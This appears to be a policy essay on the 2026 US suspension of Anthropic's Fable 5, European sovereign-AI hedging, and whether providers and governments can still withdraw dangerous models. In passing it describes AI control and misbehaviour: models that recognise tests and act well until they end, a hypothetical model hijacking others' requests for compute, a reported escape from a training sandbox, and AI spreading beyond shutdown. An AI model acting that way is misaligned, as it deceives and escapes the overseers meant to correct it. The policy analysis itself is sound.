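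As the council points out, programs that mostly buy computers do too little to create demand. A European model needs paying customers to help fund the next version. However, the council gave no budget for its proposals, and frontier research is by far the most expensive of them.

Other European leaders tried to get access back through diplomacy. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance," according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also held talks with the White House and had reason to hurry, because Anthropic had been discussing Mythos access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only days before the order. Organizations that already had access, including NATO, lost it without notice.

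At the G7 summit in Evian on June 17, President Emmanuel Macron led talks about giving allies access to the most advanced models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). With a list of approved organizations, Anthropic could have kept serving them in June instead of disabling Fable 5 for everyone. The US government later took a similar approach with Mythos 5, restoring access first to selected American organizations.

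The leaders do not seem to have agreed on a scheme. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, after informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip export controls. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, had asked mainly for guaranteed access to American chips and models but got no promise of it. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg later dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty as counterproductive.

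The return of Fable 5 removed the immediate problem, but European officials are still looking for alternatives. Reiners describes plans for closer cooperation between the EU and Canada, partly to strengthen their bargaining position. On November 30 the EU's envoy for industrial AI presented a plan to the Commission, asking for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The envoy estimated that Europe has 12 to 18 months left to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

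### Are the fears overblown?

Supporters of sovereign AI argue that access to an essential technology should not depend on a foreign government's decisions. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the suspension to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that sovereignty had become a question of business continuity (*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 2026). UpCloud would gain customers if companies left American clouds, but Schäfer is right that June's order stopped a service businesses relied on.

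Reiners thinks the fears are overblown. June's order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, and Washington can pressure its allies in ways that would do less harm to US companies. US officials also know that restrictions can drive buyers to competitors, which was one reason they relaxed controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2025. Reiners proposes that the US guarantee European access to its AI technology.

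Reiners is probably right that Washington did not intend to coerce Europe, but Europeans still lost access over a dispute they had no part in. An unintended cutoff does just as much harm to a ministry that needs the model. Such accidents may even be harder to predict than deliberate pressure, which usually comes with demands.

An access guarantee would leave all four dependencies in place and could only make a cutoff less likely. It would be most useful if it required notice before an order took effect and let approved organizations keep their access in the meantime. A general statement of goodwill would offer little protection in an emergency, because the government that made it would also decide whether to honor it. Still, negotiating a guarantee costs far less than training a frontier model, and a guarantee is the only option here that could preserve access to the best American models.

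Cedrik Neike of Siemens warned in June against confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that sovereignty is a continuum and that complete independence would be too expensive. The table supports both views. Switzerland removed three of the four dependencies for one model without making its own chips. Installed chips also keep working, so a country without a chip industry can have a usable fallback for years.

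The usual objections to sovereign AI programs are cost and quality. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defense budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. That is about $340 million a day, more than the total cost of Isambard-AI, and enough to spend the EU's €20 billion gigafactory fund in about two months. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, put the revenue gap facing Europe's sovereign-technology policies at $2 trillion.

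These numbers make it unlikely that a European government will match the leading American labs soon, but one could probably afford a fallback. In the previous section's example, two rented servers that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $438,000 a year. Ten such pairs would cost about $4.4 million a year. If each pair processed a billion tokens a day, as in that example, the ten could summarize about 950,000 documents a day, each the length of an insurance claim. Staff, testing and security would add to the cost, but the total would still be small for a national government.

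Such a fallback would remove dependence on foreign data centers, weights and operators for routine work. Some governments may not accept a Chinese model and would then need a weaker one or a larger budget. The fallback would also do little for a cybersecurity agency that needs the strongest model available to find flaws before attackers do. AI Frontiers considers cybersecurity the main area where Europe needs frontier access. It expected the June suspension to do only modest economic damage because other models could handle most tasks.

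Businesses may be less willing than governments to pay for sovereignty. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more. Public agencies could provide steadier demand. European governments may also find it easier to switch now than later because, according to AI Frontiers, American models are not yet deeply embedded in their administrations or critical infrastructure.

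Proposals also differ on how Europe should use new data centers. The French council wants enough computing to develop European models and does not want American companies to take all of it. AI Frontiers suggests renting some of it to American labs, which badly need capacity. In May, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing from xAI. If American labs depended on European data centers, a cutoff would also hurt them, so the US government might hesitate to order one.

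Renting to American labs would not give Europe the weights or exempt the operator from US law, so European agencies could still lose access overnight. The leverage would be weakest in a case like June's, when officials acted within hours on a security warning. A government could combine the two approaches by renting out most of a data center and reserving some servers for an open-weight model that its own staff can run.

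AI Frontiers also proposes that countries such as France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Canada share the cost, as European governments did with the Eurofighter Typhoon. This would make a larger model or data center affordable. But each country would then depend on its partners instead of on the US government, so the agreement would have to specify who holds copies of the weights and whether one member could stop the others from using them.

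## Why safety arguments rely on the power to withdraw a model

Many people who work on AI safety want providers to keep the power to withdraw models, even though customers hedge against it, so that someone can stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. A provider, or a government acting through it, can use this power to stop a model's use everywhere at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

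### The argument step by step

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, gave an early full version of the argument for an off switch. In outline, it runs:

1. Tests before release miss some dangers.
2. Developers therefore need to be able to correct a model after release.
3. If they control access to the model, they can restrict or remove it for all users at once.
4. Releasing a model can therefore be acceptable even when nobody is certain that it is safe.

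O'Brien and colleagues defend the first three steps at length. They leave the fourth implicit, but a developer that releases a model without being sure it is safe relies on a similar step.

Tests miss dangers partly because a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Some problems appear only when the model interacts with other software, or when people deliberately misuse it. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Other dangers arise after testing, because users find ways to make a model more capable, such as connecting it to tools or building agents with it.

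In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour after a long period of safe use. This makes agents practical for the first time, and a political group uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding protections.

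The company in this example never shuts the model down. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction a developer can make: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, forbidding high-stakes uses, and, last, shutting the model down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need continuous monitoring and agreed thresholds to know when to use these measures.

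The third step holds only while the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues say their corrections are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. They also worry about business partners that hold a copy of the weights, and want contracts to require those partners to follow the developer's decisions. For example, Anthropic could not shut down the Pentagon's Claude Gov after delivery.

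### How fast a withdrawal has to be

Whether the fourth step holds depends on how long a dangerous model stays in use. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $1 million a day for a year if it were safe, but has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would eliminate the benefits and cause $100 million of harm a day (these numbers are invented). If nobody could withdraw it, the expected harm over the year would be 5% × $100 million × 365, or about $1.8 billion, against an expected benefit of $347 million. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model within 10 days, the expected harm would fall to $50 million and release would be worthwhile.

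In general, release is worthwhile if

days until withdrawal < (1 − p) × 365 × B / (p × H)

where p is the chance of a flaw, B is the daily benefit of a safe model and H is the daily harm from a flawed one. In the example, the limit is 69 days.

Those days include the time to notice the harm, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Disabling a hosted model takes hours at most, but noticing the harm could take weeks. Deciding to act could also take weeks if disabling the model would hurt many customers. Disabling the model faster would do little to shorten either delay.

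The formula also assumes that the harm stops when the developer shuts down the model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it widely. Shutting down the model might prevent it from producing another design, but the original would still be circulating. For dangers like this, the developer has to rely on tests before release and on filters that block the answer before it reaches the user.

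The power to withdraw a model could even make releases riskier if companies treated it as a reason to test less. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may push developers to release models early and rely too heavily on later corrections.

### Stopping a model, a provider or AI in general

The safety argument depends only on the power to stop one model. People who debate "kill switches" often confuse this with the power to stop everything one provider offers, or advanced AI everywhere.

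A provider that stops one model can usually leave its older ones running, but this may be unsafe if they share its flaw. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. The company shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behavior.

If all of a provider's models were suspect, it would have to stop its whole service, but the rest of the industry would keep operating. A provider can also stop its service in a single country, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it blocked users in Italy.

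No single company can stop advanced AI across the industry. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be hard to reach.

To halt dangerous AI activities worldwide, governments would need far more than a provider's ability to switch off its own models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the measures required. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the measures concern chips, because developers need large numbers of them to train leading models. Authorities would track chip shipments, gather the chips in registered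 data centers and inspect how they are used. For most of the plans the paper examines, governments would also have to protect model weights from theft and restrict open releases.

Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for 35 such measures. They find no technical obstacle to 15, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers. Another eight, including chips that can securely report their own location, lack a working prototype. Most of the plans depend on at least some of these unready measures.

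Responding to an emergency would be harder still. Officials could fairly easily shut down known data centers if a dangerous AI system were running only there, but Barnett and colleagues are not sure that anyone could stop one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research on options such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid, a more drastic step than disabling a model on Anthropic's servers.

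### What the existing powers can reach

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

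The Commission can fine providers that don't comply with its requests. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has also drafted rules for evaluating models, choosing independent experts and protecting providers' procedural rights.

Article 93 concerns the EU market, so the Commission couldn't use it to stop Americans from using a model in the United States. A provider might still withdraw the model everywhere if it couldn't separate its European users from the rest. Anthropic had this problem with foreign users in June. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep running.

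OpenAI can cut off access to its models much faster, but only inside the company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, including those that train and evaluate models, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from stored copies of earlier permissions.

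Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) links the 35-second shutdown limit to research work. Control Room therefore does not cover an insurer's use of GPT-5.5 through the API. OpenAI says it has other ways to take down its public services.

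OpenAI has also promised that if a model reaches the company's highest risk level, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the commitment is voluntary.

The U.S. order in June relied on export controls, which Congress did not design for shutting down a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a power for that purpose. It would require large providers to be able to restrict or shut down their most expensive systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A provider that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under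 new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies only to providers that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems and offer them to others through an API or hosted service. A bank running an open-weight model only for its own staff would not be covered.

| Power | Status | What it can stop | What it leaves running |
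|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Use elsewhere; downloaded copies |
| US export controls | Used in June | Foreigners' access to a model, and in practice everyone's if the provider can't tell them apart | Models the order doesn't name |
| OpenAI's Control Room | In use | OpenAI's own research jobs | OpenAI's public services; other companies' models |
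| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | A large provider's hosted system, after an incident | Models that organizations run for themselves |

None of these comes close to a general halt.

### Mistakes and misuse

A government that can have a model withdrawn might do so by mistake, or to punish a company it dislikes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest three signs of the riskiest interventions: the government acts before an expected harm has happened, restricts people other than those who cause it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. June's order had all three signs, each of which they think should require the government to give a stronger justification.

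Supporters of an off switch reply that governments will intervene in an emergency anyway, so they should write the rules beforehand. Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful we need kill switch disaster strikes* that officials should restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The bill requires any order to be proportionate and defines the incidents that would justify one, such as unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.

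The June jailbreak would probably not have met that standard, since researchers found it by probing the model and nobody had reported harm on that scale. But another, much broader part of the definition covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing a safety restriction without permission. An official who wanted a reason to act could probably find one in that part of the definition.

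The bill's appeal process would also be slow for customers. A provider would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the provider got an answer, and longer if the provider had to go to court. This would still be better than the situation in June, when Anthropic had no set procedure for challenging the claims against it, but the bill would not prevent officials from using export controls again.

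Providers that act early will also make some mistakes. They can restore a model they withdrew wrongly, whereas the victims of a real catastrophe may not recover. But after repeated false alarms, staff would learn to ignore warnings and customers would learn to resist every shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suggest setting a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for withdrawing the model.

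### Relying on a single control point

Safety arguments that rely on an off switch assume that it will work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch failed during an escape from a restricted training environment in September.

OpenAI built Control Room to fail safely. If the system goes down or someone tampers with it, research jobs lose permission to run until it is working again. This suits research, where a few idle hours cost OpenAI money but don't cut off customers. On a public service, the same design would cut off all users whenever the control system had a fault, and an attacker could cause an outage deliberately.

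A second organization could stop a model if the first failed to. O'Brien and colleagues suggest cloud companies, since most large AI deployments run on their computers. They also point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop the line. Giving more people the power to stop a model makes it more likely that someone will act in time, but also creates more opportunities to misuse that power.

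Narayanan and Kapoor raise a deeper objection to centralized control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology rather than a coming superintelligence. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because they expect such limits to fail as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Meanwhile, the limits would leave more of the economy dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

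They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and absorb harm. To stop phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), for example, they would improve email filters and browser protections instead of trying to build a model that refuses to write persuasive emails. These defenses would still work if someone leaked a model's weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize export controls, licensing and bans on open-weight models, but they don't argue that a provider should keep serving a model it has found to be dangerous, so their challenge to the off switch is weaker than it may seem. They assume that organizations will shut down systems that misbehave. In one example, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tries to steal them, and they expect its owner to stop and redesign it at once.

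Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply with Barnett and colleagues, because a worldwide halt would need the kind of central control that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Barnett and colleagues accept that a halt would greatly expand government authority, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require more intrusive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend promoting them cautiously and being ready to change course.

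Much of this dispute depends on how likely a superintelligence is, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for estimating that. They would presumably also object to the 5% in the earlier example. But withdrawing a model faster reduces the expected harm at any probability above zero, so the case for being able to stop a single model doesn't require agreement on the probability.

The two approaches also work together. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to the best models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models are not far behind. That could be enough time for hospitals and power companies to fix the flaws a withdrawn model had learned to exploit, but only if they have the staff and money.

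### When a model becomes too costly to stop

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that customers' dependence on a model could make it hard to shut down. In their examples of quick withdrawals, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to build on it.

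Stopping a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year would be a much harder decision. A shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The provider would lose revenue, and some customers might leave for a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues expected the problem to grow as more people used the models for more sensitive work. They expected customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators to press companies not to act. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about business continuity when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

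This pressure matters in the earlier example because it delays withdrawal. If the developer took 20 days to notice the flaw and then spent 60 days arguing with its largest customers, it would miss the 69-day limit even if its switch worked instantly.

A company can keep the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers while cutting off everyone else, but this doesn't always work. In one case in the paper, attackers can trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The company considers such a list but rejects it because the attackers might break into the approved accounts.

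Reducing the financial cost of withdrawing a model could also make providers less reluctant to do it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a shared fund, like those shipowners use for large losses, to cover part of a company's costs when it has to withdraw a model. They also suggest exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a provider wouldn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early. These exceptions would shift some of the cost to customers, who have been asking for the opposite in their contracts.

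Their main answer is to prepare customers for a withdrawal. They want developers to require fallbacks by contract, especially for critical infrastructure. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Similarly, under the Kill Switch Act, the department is to consider requiring providers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

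## Whether hedging weakens the power to withdraw a model

Customers with a fallback lose less when a provider withdraws a dangerous model, so the provider should find it easier to withdraw one. But a fallback can also let customers continue work that someone had good reason to stop. Which effect is stronger depends on the type of hedge and on whether the aim is to stop one model, everything one provider offers, or advanced AI everywhere.

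| Hedge | Withdrawing one model | Stopping one provider's service | Halting advanced AI everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failover to a second provider | Works; the task moves to another model | Works; the task moves to the other provider | Works if the halt covers both providers |
| Long notice terms | Slower, unless the contract has a safety exception | Slower, unless the contract has a safety exception | Little effect, because the law overrides contracts |
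| Self-hosted open weights | Fails for copies that customers already hold | Stops the provider's servers but not the copies | Harder, because officials must find every copy |
| Sovereign AI program | Works, unless the program holds the weights | Works against a foreign provider's own servers | Harder, because another government must agree |

### How each hedge affects each power

A gateway can't restore a proprietary model that its developer has disabled. In June, gateways could only redirect Fable 5 requests to other models.

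Open-weight models that several companies host are an exception. If one of the 11 hosts in He and colleagues' tests withdrew Llama 3.3 70B for safety reasons, a gateway could automatically send requests to another host running the same weights. All 11 hosts would have to decide separately to withdraw the model to end its use across them.

Long notice periods can delay a withdrawal the provider wants to make. In the previous section's example, a developer had to withdraw a flawed model within 69 days for its release to have been worthwhile. A contract that promised six months' notice with no exceptions would force the developer to choose between breaking the contract and missing that limit by almost four months. Terms that stop customers' fees during an outage also make withdrawal more expensive for the provider. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to settle refunds in advance, so that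 the cost doesn't become a reason to keep a dangerous model running.

Most of the loss of control over an open-weight model happens when the developer publishes the weights, before any customer hedges. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall published weights, so a company that stores Kimi K3.1 Pro adds one more copy to the many that already exist.

If a company runs its copy on rented servers rather than its own, a cloud company can still stop the model. Many companies would probably rent, since Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two eight-GPU servers.

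Sovereign AI programs matter most for a worldwide halt. Suppose a halt needs the agreement of two governments, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that both agree is 64%. With five governments, the chance that all agree falls to 33%. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Europe's programs probably change little so far. A halt already needs China's cooperation, and Isambard-AI or Alps would be easy to include in one because their locations are public. A public supercomputer is much easier to inspect than the same number of chips spread across private offices.

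### One hundred workloads

Suppose 100 workloads, such as claims summaries or customer chat, all use a proprietary hosted model called A. Sixty have no substitute. Another 25 can move to a second hosted provider, and 15 can move to an open-weight model on their owners' hardware. (These numbers are invented.)

| Action | Workloads still using A | Workloads that stop | Workloads that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
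| Withdraw A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Halt all hosted models | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| Halt all hosted models, if nobody had hedged | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Withdrawing model A ends its use in all 100 workloads, so the hedges have not weakened the power to withdraw it. They have reduced the number of workloads that stop from 100 to 60. If A itself is the danger, this is a clear gain, because A is no longer in use and 40 workloads keep running.

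The hedges weaken a halt of all hosted models only because 15 workloads have local models. If those 15 had a second hosted provider instead, withdrawing A would still stop only 60 workloads, but halting all hosted models would stop all 100. A company can therefore protect itself against losing one model without weakening a broader halt.

The example optimistically assumes that switching works immediately. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model in a running AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 13% said the swap took almost no effort, while 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month.

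If the 40 workloads in the example behaved like these swaps, about five would move almost at once and about 14 would still be down after a month. Withdrawing A would then stop 95 workloads at first, and 74 would still be down a month later. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for companies that have tested a substitute, since they have already done much of the work of switching, but it may be realistic for those that have only signed a contract with a second provider. In an IBM survey, about 70% of executives said it would be hard to switch their main AI vendor or model, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026).

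The example also counts every workload equally. One agent that controls a power station could matter more than the other 99 workloads combined. If that agent is among the 15 with local models, the broader halt would stop 85% of the workloads but not the most important one.

Finally, the example is about a danger that comes from the model itself. If the danger comes from the task, such as an agent searching for ways into other companies' networks, withdrawing A doesn't help when another model can do the same job, and the 40 workloads that continue count as a failure.

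### Why cheaper withdrawals could come sooner

Providers and regulators usually have to decide before they are certain that a model is dangerous. On a simple view, withdrawing it is worthwhile if

q × H > C

where q is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the daily harm if it is, and C is the daily cost of withdrawing it.

Suppose stopping any of the 100 workloads costs $100,000 a day, and a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm a day. With no hedges, withdrawing A costs $10 million a day, so withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance that A is dangerous is above 10%. With the hedges, the 60 workloads that stop cost $6 million a day. If the other 40 each lose $10,000 a day because their substitutes are slightly worse, the total is $6.4 million a day and the threshold falls to 6.4%.

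If investigators' estimate of the danger rises by one percentage point a day, they will reach the lower threshold 3.6 days sooner. Withdrawing the model then would prevent $360 million of harm if the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the extra days without it would cost customers about $23 million.

This is the best argument that hedging helps safety, and it supports O'Brien and colleagues' advice to require fallbacks. They caution that customers may promise to maintain a backup and then neglect it, and that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback. A company that feels protected by its backup might give AI work that it would otherwise have kept with its staff.

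The argument is also stronger for regulators than for providers. A regulator should count all customers' losses, which hedging reduces. A provider also cares about its own revenue, and a customer that can move to a competitor in seconds may not come back. In the example, 40 customers can leave A's provider the day it acts. Without hedges, they would have had to wait or start looking for a replacement.

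Falling back to an older model from the same provider avoids some of this conflict. In June, customers who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 kept working without leaving Anthropic. But this fallback fails if the older model has the same flaw or the provider has to stop its whole service. A provider that wants to be able to act quickly should therefore keep an older model ready, and its most important customers should also have a second provider.

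The June withdrawal of Fable 5 is a poor test of whether hedging makes withdrawals come sooner. The model had been available for only about four days and had drawn 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, according to *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) from Vercel, which runs a gateway that many companies use. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 by then, so withdrawing it caused little disruption whether or not they had hedged. There is also no public sign that officials considered customers' fallbacks before they acted.

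The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Because the letter required a license rather than banning the export outright, the Commerce Department could later authorize release to specific trusted partners while keeping the controls in place for everyone else. Such exceptions reduce the harm from a withdrawal even for organizations that have no substitute.

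Withdrawing a model still causes some losses even when every customer has a fallback. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. A hospital that used Fable 5 to find flaws in its own systems could switch to a weaker model, but might miss flaws that Fable 5 would have found.

Hedging makes all withdrawals easier, including mistaken and abusive ones. A government that wants to punish a provider, for example, will face less public anger if most of the provider's customers can keep working. The rules for ordering a withdrawal therefore become more important as hedging spreads.

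### How the danger can survive the switch

When a provider withdraws a model, customers may move their work to one with weaker safeguards, such as GLM-5.2. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the methods for reducing these models' risks as immature.

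Hosted models have some of the same weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to attack the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted. However, OpenAI can stop offering fine-tuning for a hosted model or close an attacker's account, while nobody can block fine-tuning or cut off access when the model is on the attacker's own computer.

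How much this matters depends on the customer. An insurer that moves its claims summaries to GLM-5.2 probably creates little new danger. Moving an agent that can write and run code on the company's network is more worrying, because a provider may no longer be watching for misuse. Criminals can open an account with another provider or download weights themselves, so discouraging businesses from hedging would do little to stop them.

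A more direct problem for failover is that the backup model may have the same flaw as the withdrawn one. If the government was right that the capability exposed by the June jailbreak was dangerous, and Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 had it too, a customer whose gateway switched to GPT-5.5 would still have been using a model with that dangerous capability. The order would have left other models with the capability running.

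In the 100-workload example, suppose the second provider's model has the same flaw as A. Withdrawing A still stops 60 workloads, but 25 continue on a flawed model. If the local model has the flaw too, 40 continue on flawed models. Officials who looked only at requests to A would see them fall to zero and might conclude that they had solved the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues anticipate this problem in a hypothetical case where attackers trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The company alerts its competitors and regulators, who meet to discuss whether other models need to come off the market. They would have to meet quickly, because a gateway can move customers to another flawed model within seconds.

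### Did the June suspension drive customers out of reach?

The other objection is that each withdrawal encourages customers to prepare alternatives that can't be switched off. In the example, halting all hosted models stops 85 workloads. If each withdrawal led another five customers to prepare a local model, the same halt would stop only 70 workloads after three withdrawals. Providers and governments would then have a reason to save the power to withdraw models for a serious emergency.

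Companies had begun much of their hedging before the June order, although many talked about reducing their dependence after it. In January, 81% of the large companies that a16z surveyed were already using or testing three or more model families. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose sharply, from 11% in April to 29% in June, but the June figure combines the days before and after the order.

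Daily figures help a little. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives shares for June 24 and August 22, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives the average for August.

| Period | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Not yet released |
| June | 29% | Available June 9–12 |
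| June 24 | 28.4% | Suspended |
| August | 56% | Available |
| August 22 | 62% | Available |

Twelve days into the suspension, the share was about the same as the June average. The biggest increase came after Fable 5 had returned. Vercel may calculate its monthly and daily figures differently, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of users leaving suddenly in June.

Customers may have reacted late, since moving an application can take weeks. The survey firms and gateways have not separated a delayed reaction from other causes, and price is an obvious one. Vercel calculated that open-weight models cost about a tenth of the average price per token on its gateway. The release of new models is another possible cause. GLM-5.2 became available through an API on June 16, four days after the order, and its daily traffic on the gateway grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. It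 cost roughly a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, so it might have grown quickly even without the suspension.

Companies also had reason to consider open models because they were concerned about their data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) linked the growing interest in open models and sovereign AI to companies' demand for guaranteed control of their data. The retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 would have encouraged that interest even if the government had never intervened.

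Data from other companies is no more conclusive. In *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, Blake (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of business tokens in an index from the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. That increase also began after the suspension ended. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, found that the share of companies using only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. This fits the claim that the events of June encouraged diversification. However, Okta described a move that was already under way, and one month's change is weak evidence of a cause.

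Spending changed much less than token use. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about the same as in April. In August, open-weight models handled more than half of the tokens but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Customers seem to have moved large amounts of inexpensive work to open-weight models while continuing to pay for proprietary models where mistakes would be more serious.

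A company can use an open-weight model without running it itself. Vercel's monthly share includes traffic to four Chinese developers that serve their own models. An order against Anthropic would no longer affect a company that had moved from Claude to DeepSeek's API, but DeepSeek could still cut it off. In the example, that company's workload would be among the 25 that a halt of all hosted models would stop, if China agreed to join the halt.

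Governments' reactions are more direct evidence of concern about the order. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed, and *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (Computer Weekly, 2026) described similar worries in Britain. The French council's proposals also explicitly responded to the events of June. But these were calls for new programs, and the AI factories, Isambard-AI and Apertus all came before the order.

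The June suspension gave companies and governments a new reason to hedge and probably sped up some plans, but the evidence doesn't show that it led them to move many workloads to models that can't be withdrawn. A better test would compare companies that lost Fable 5 with similar ones that had never used it, and count how many in each group began running models on their own hardware.

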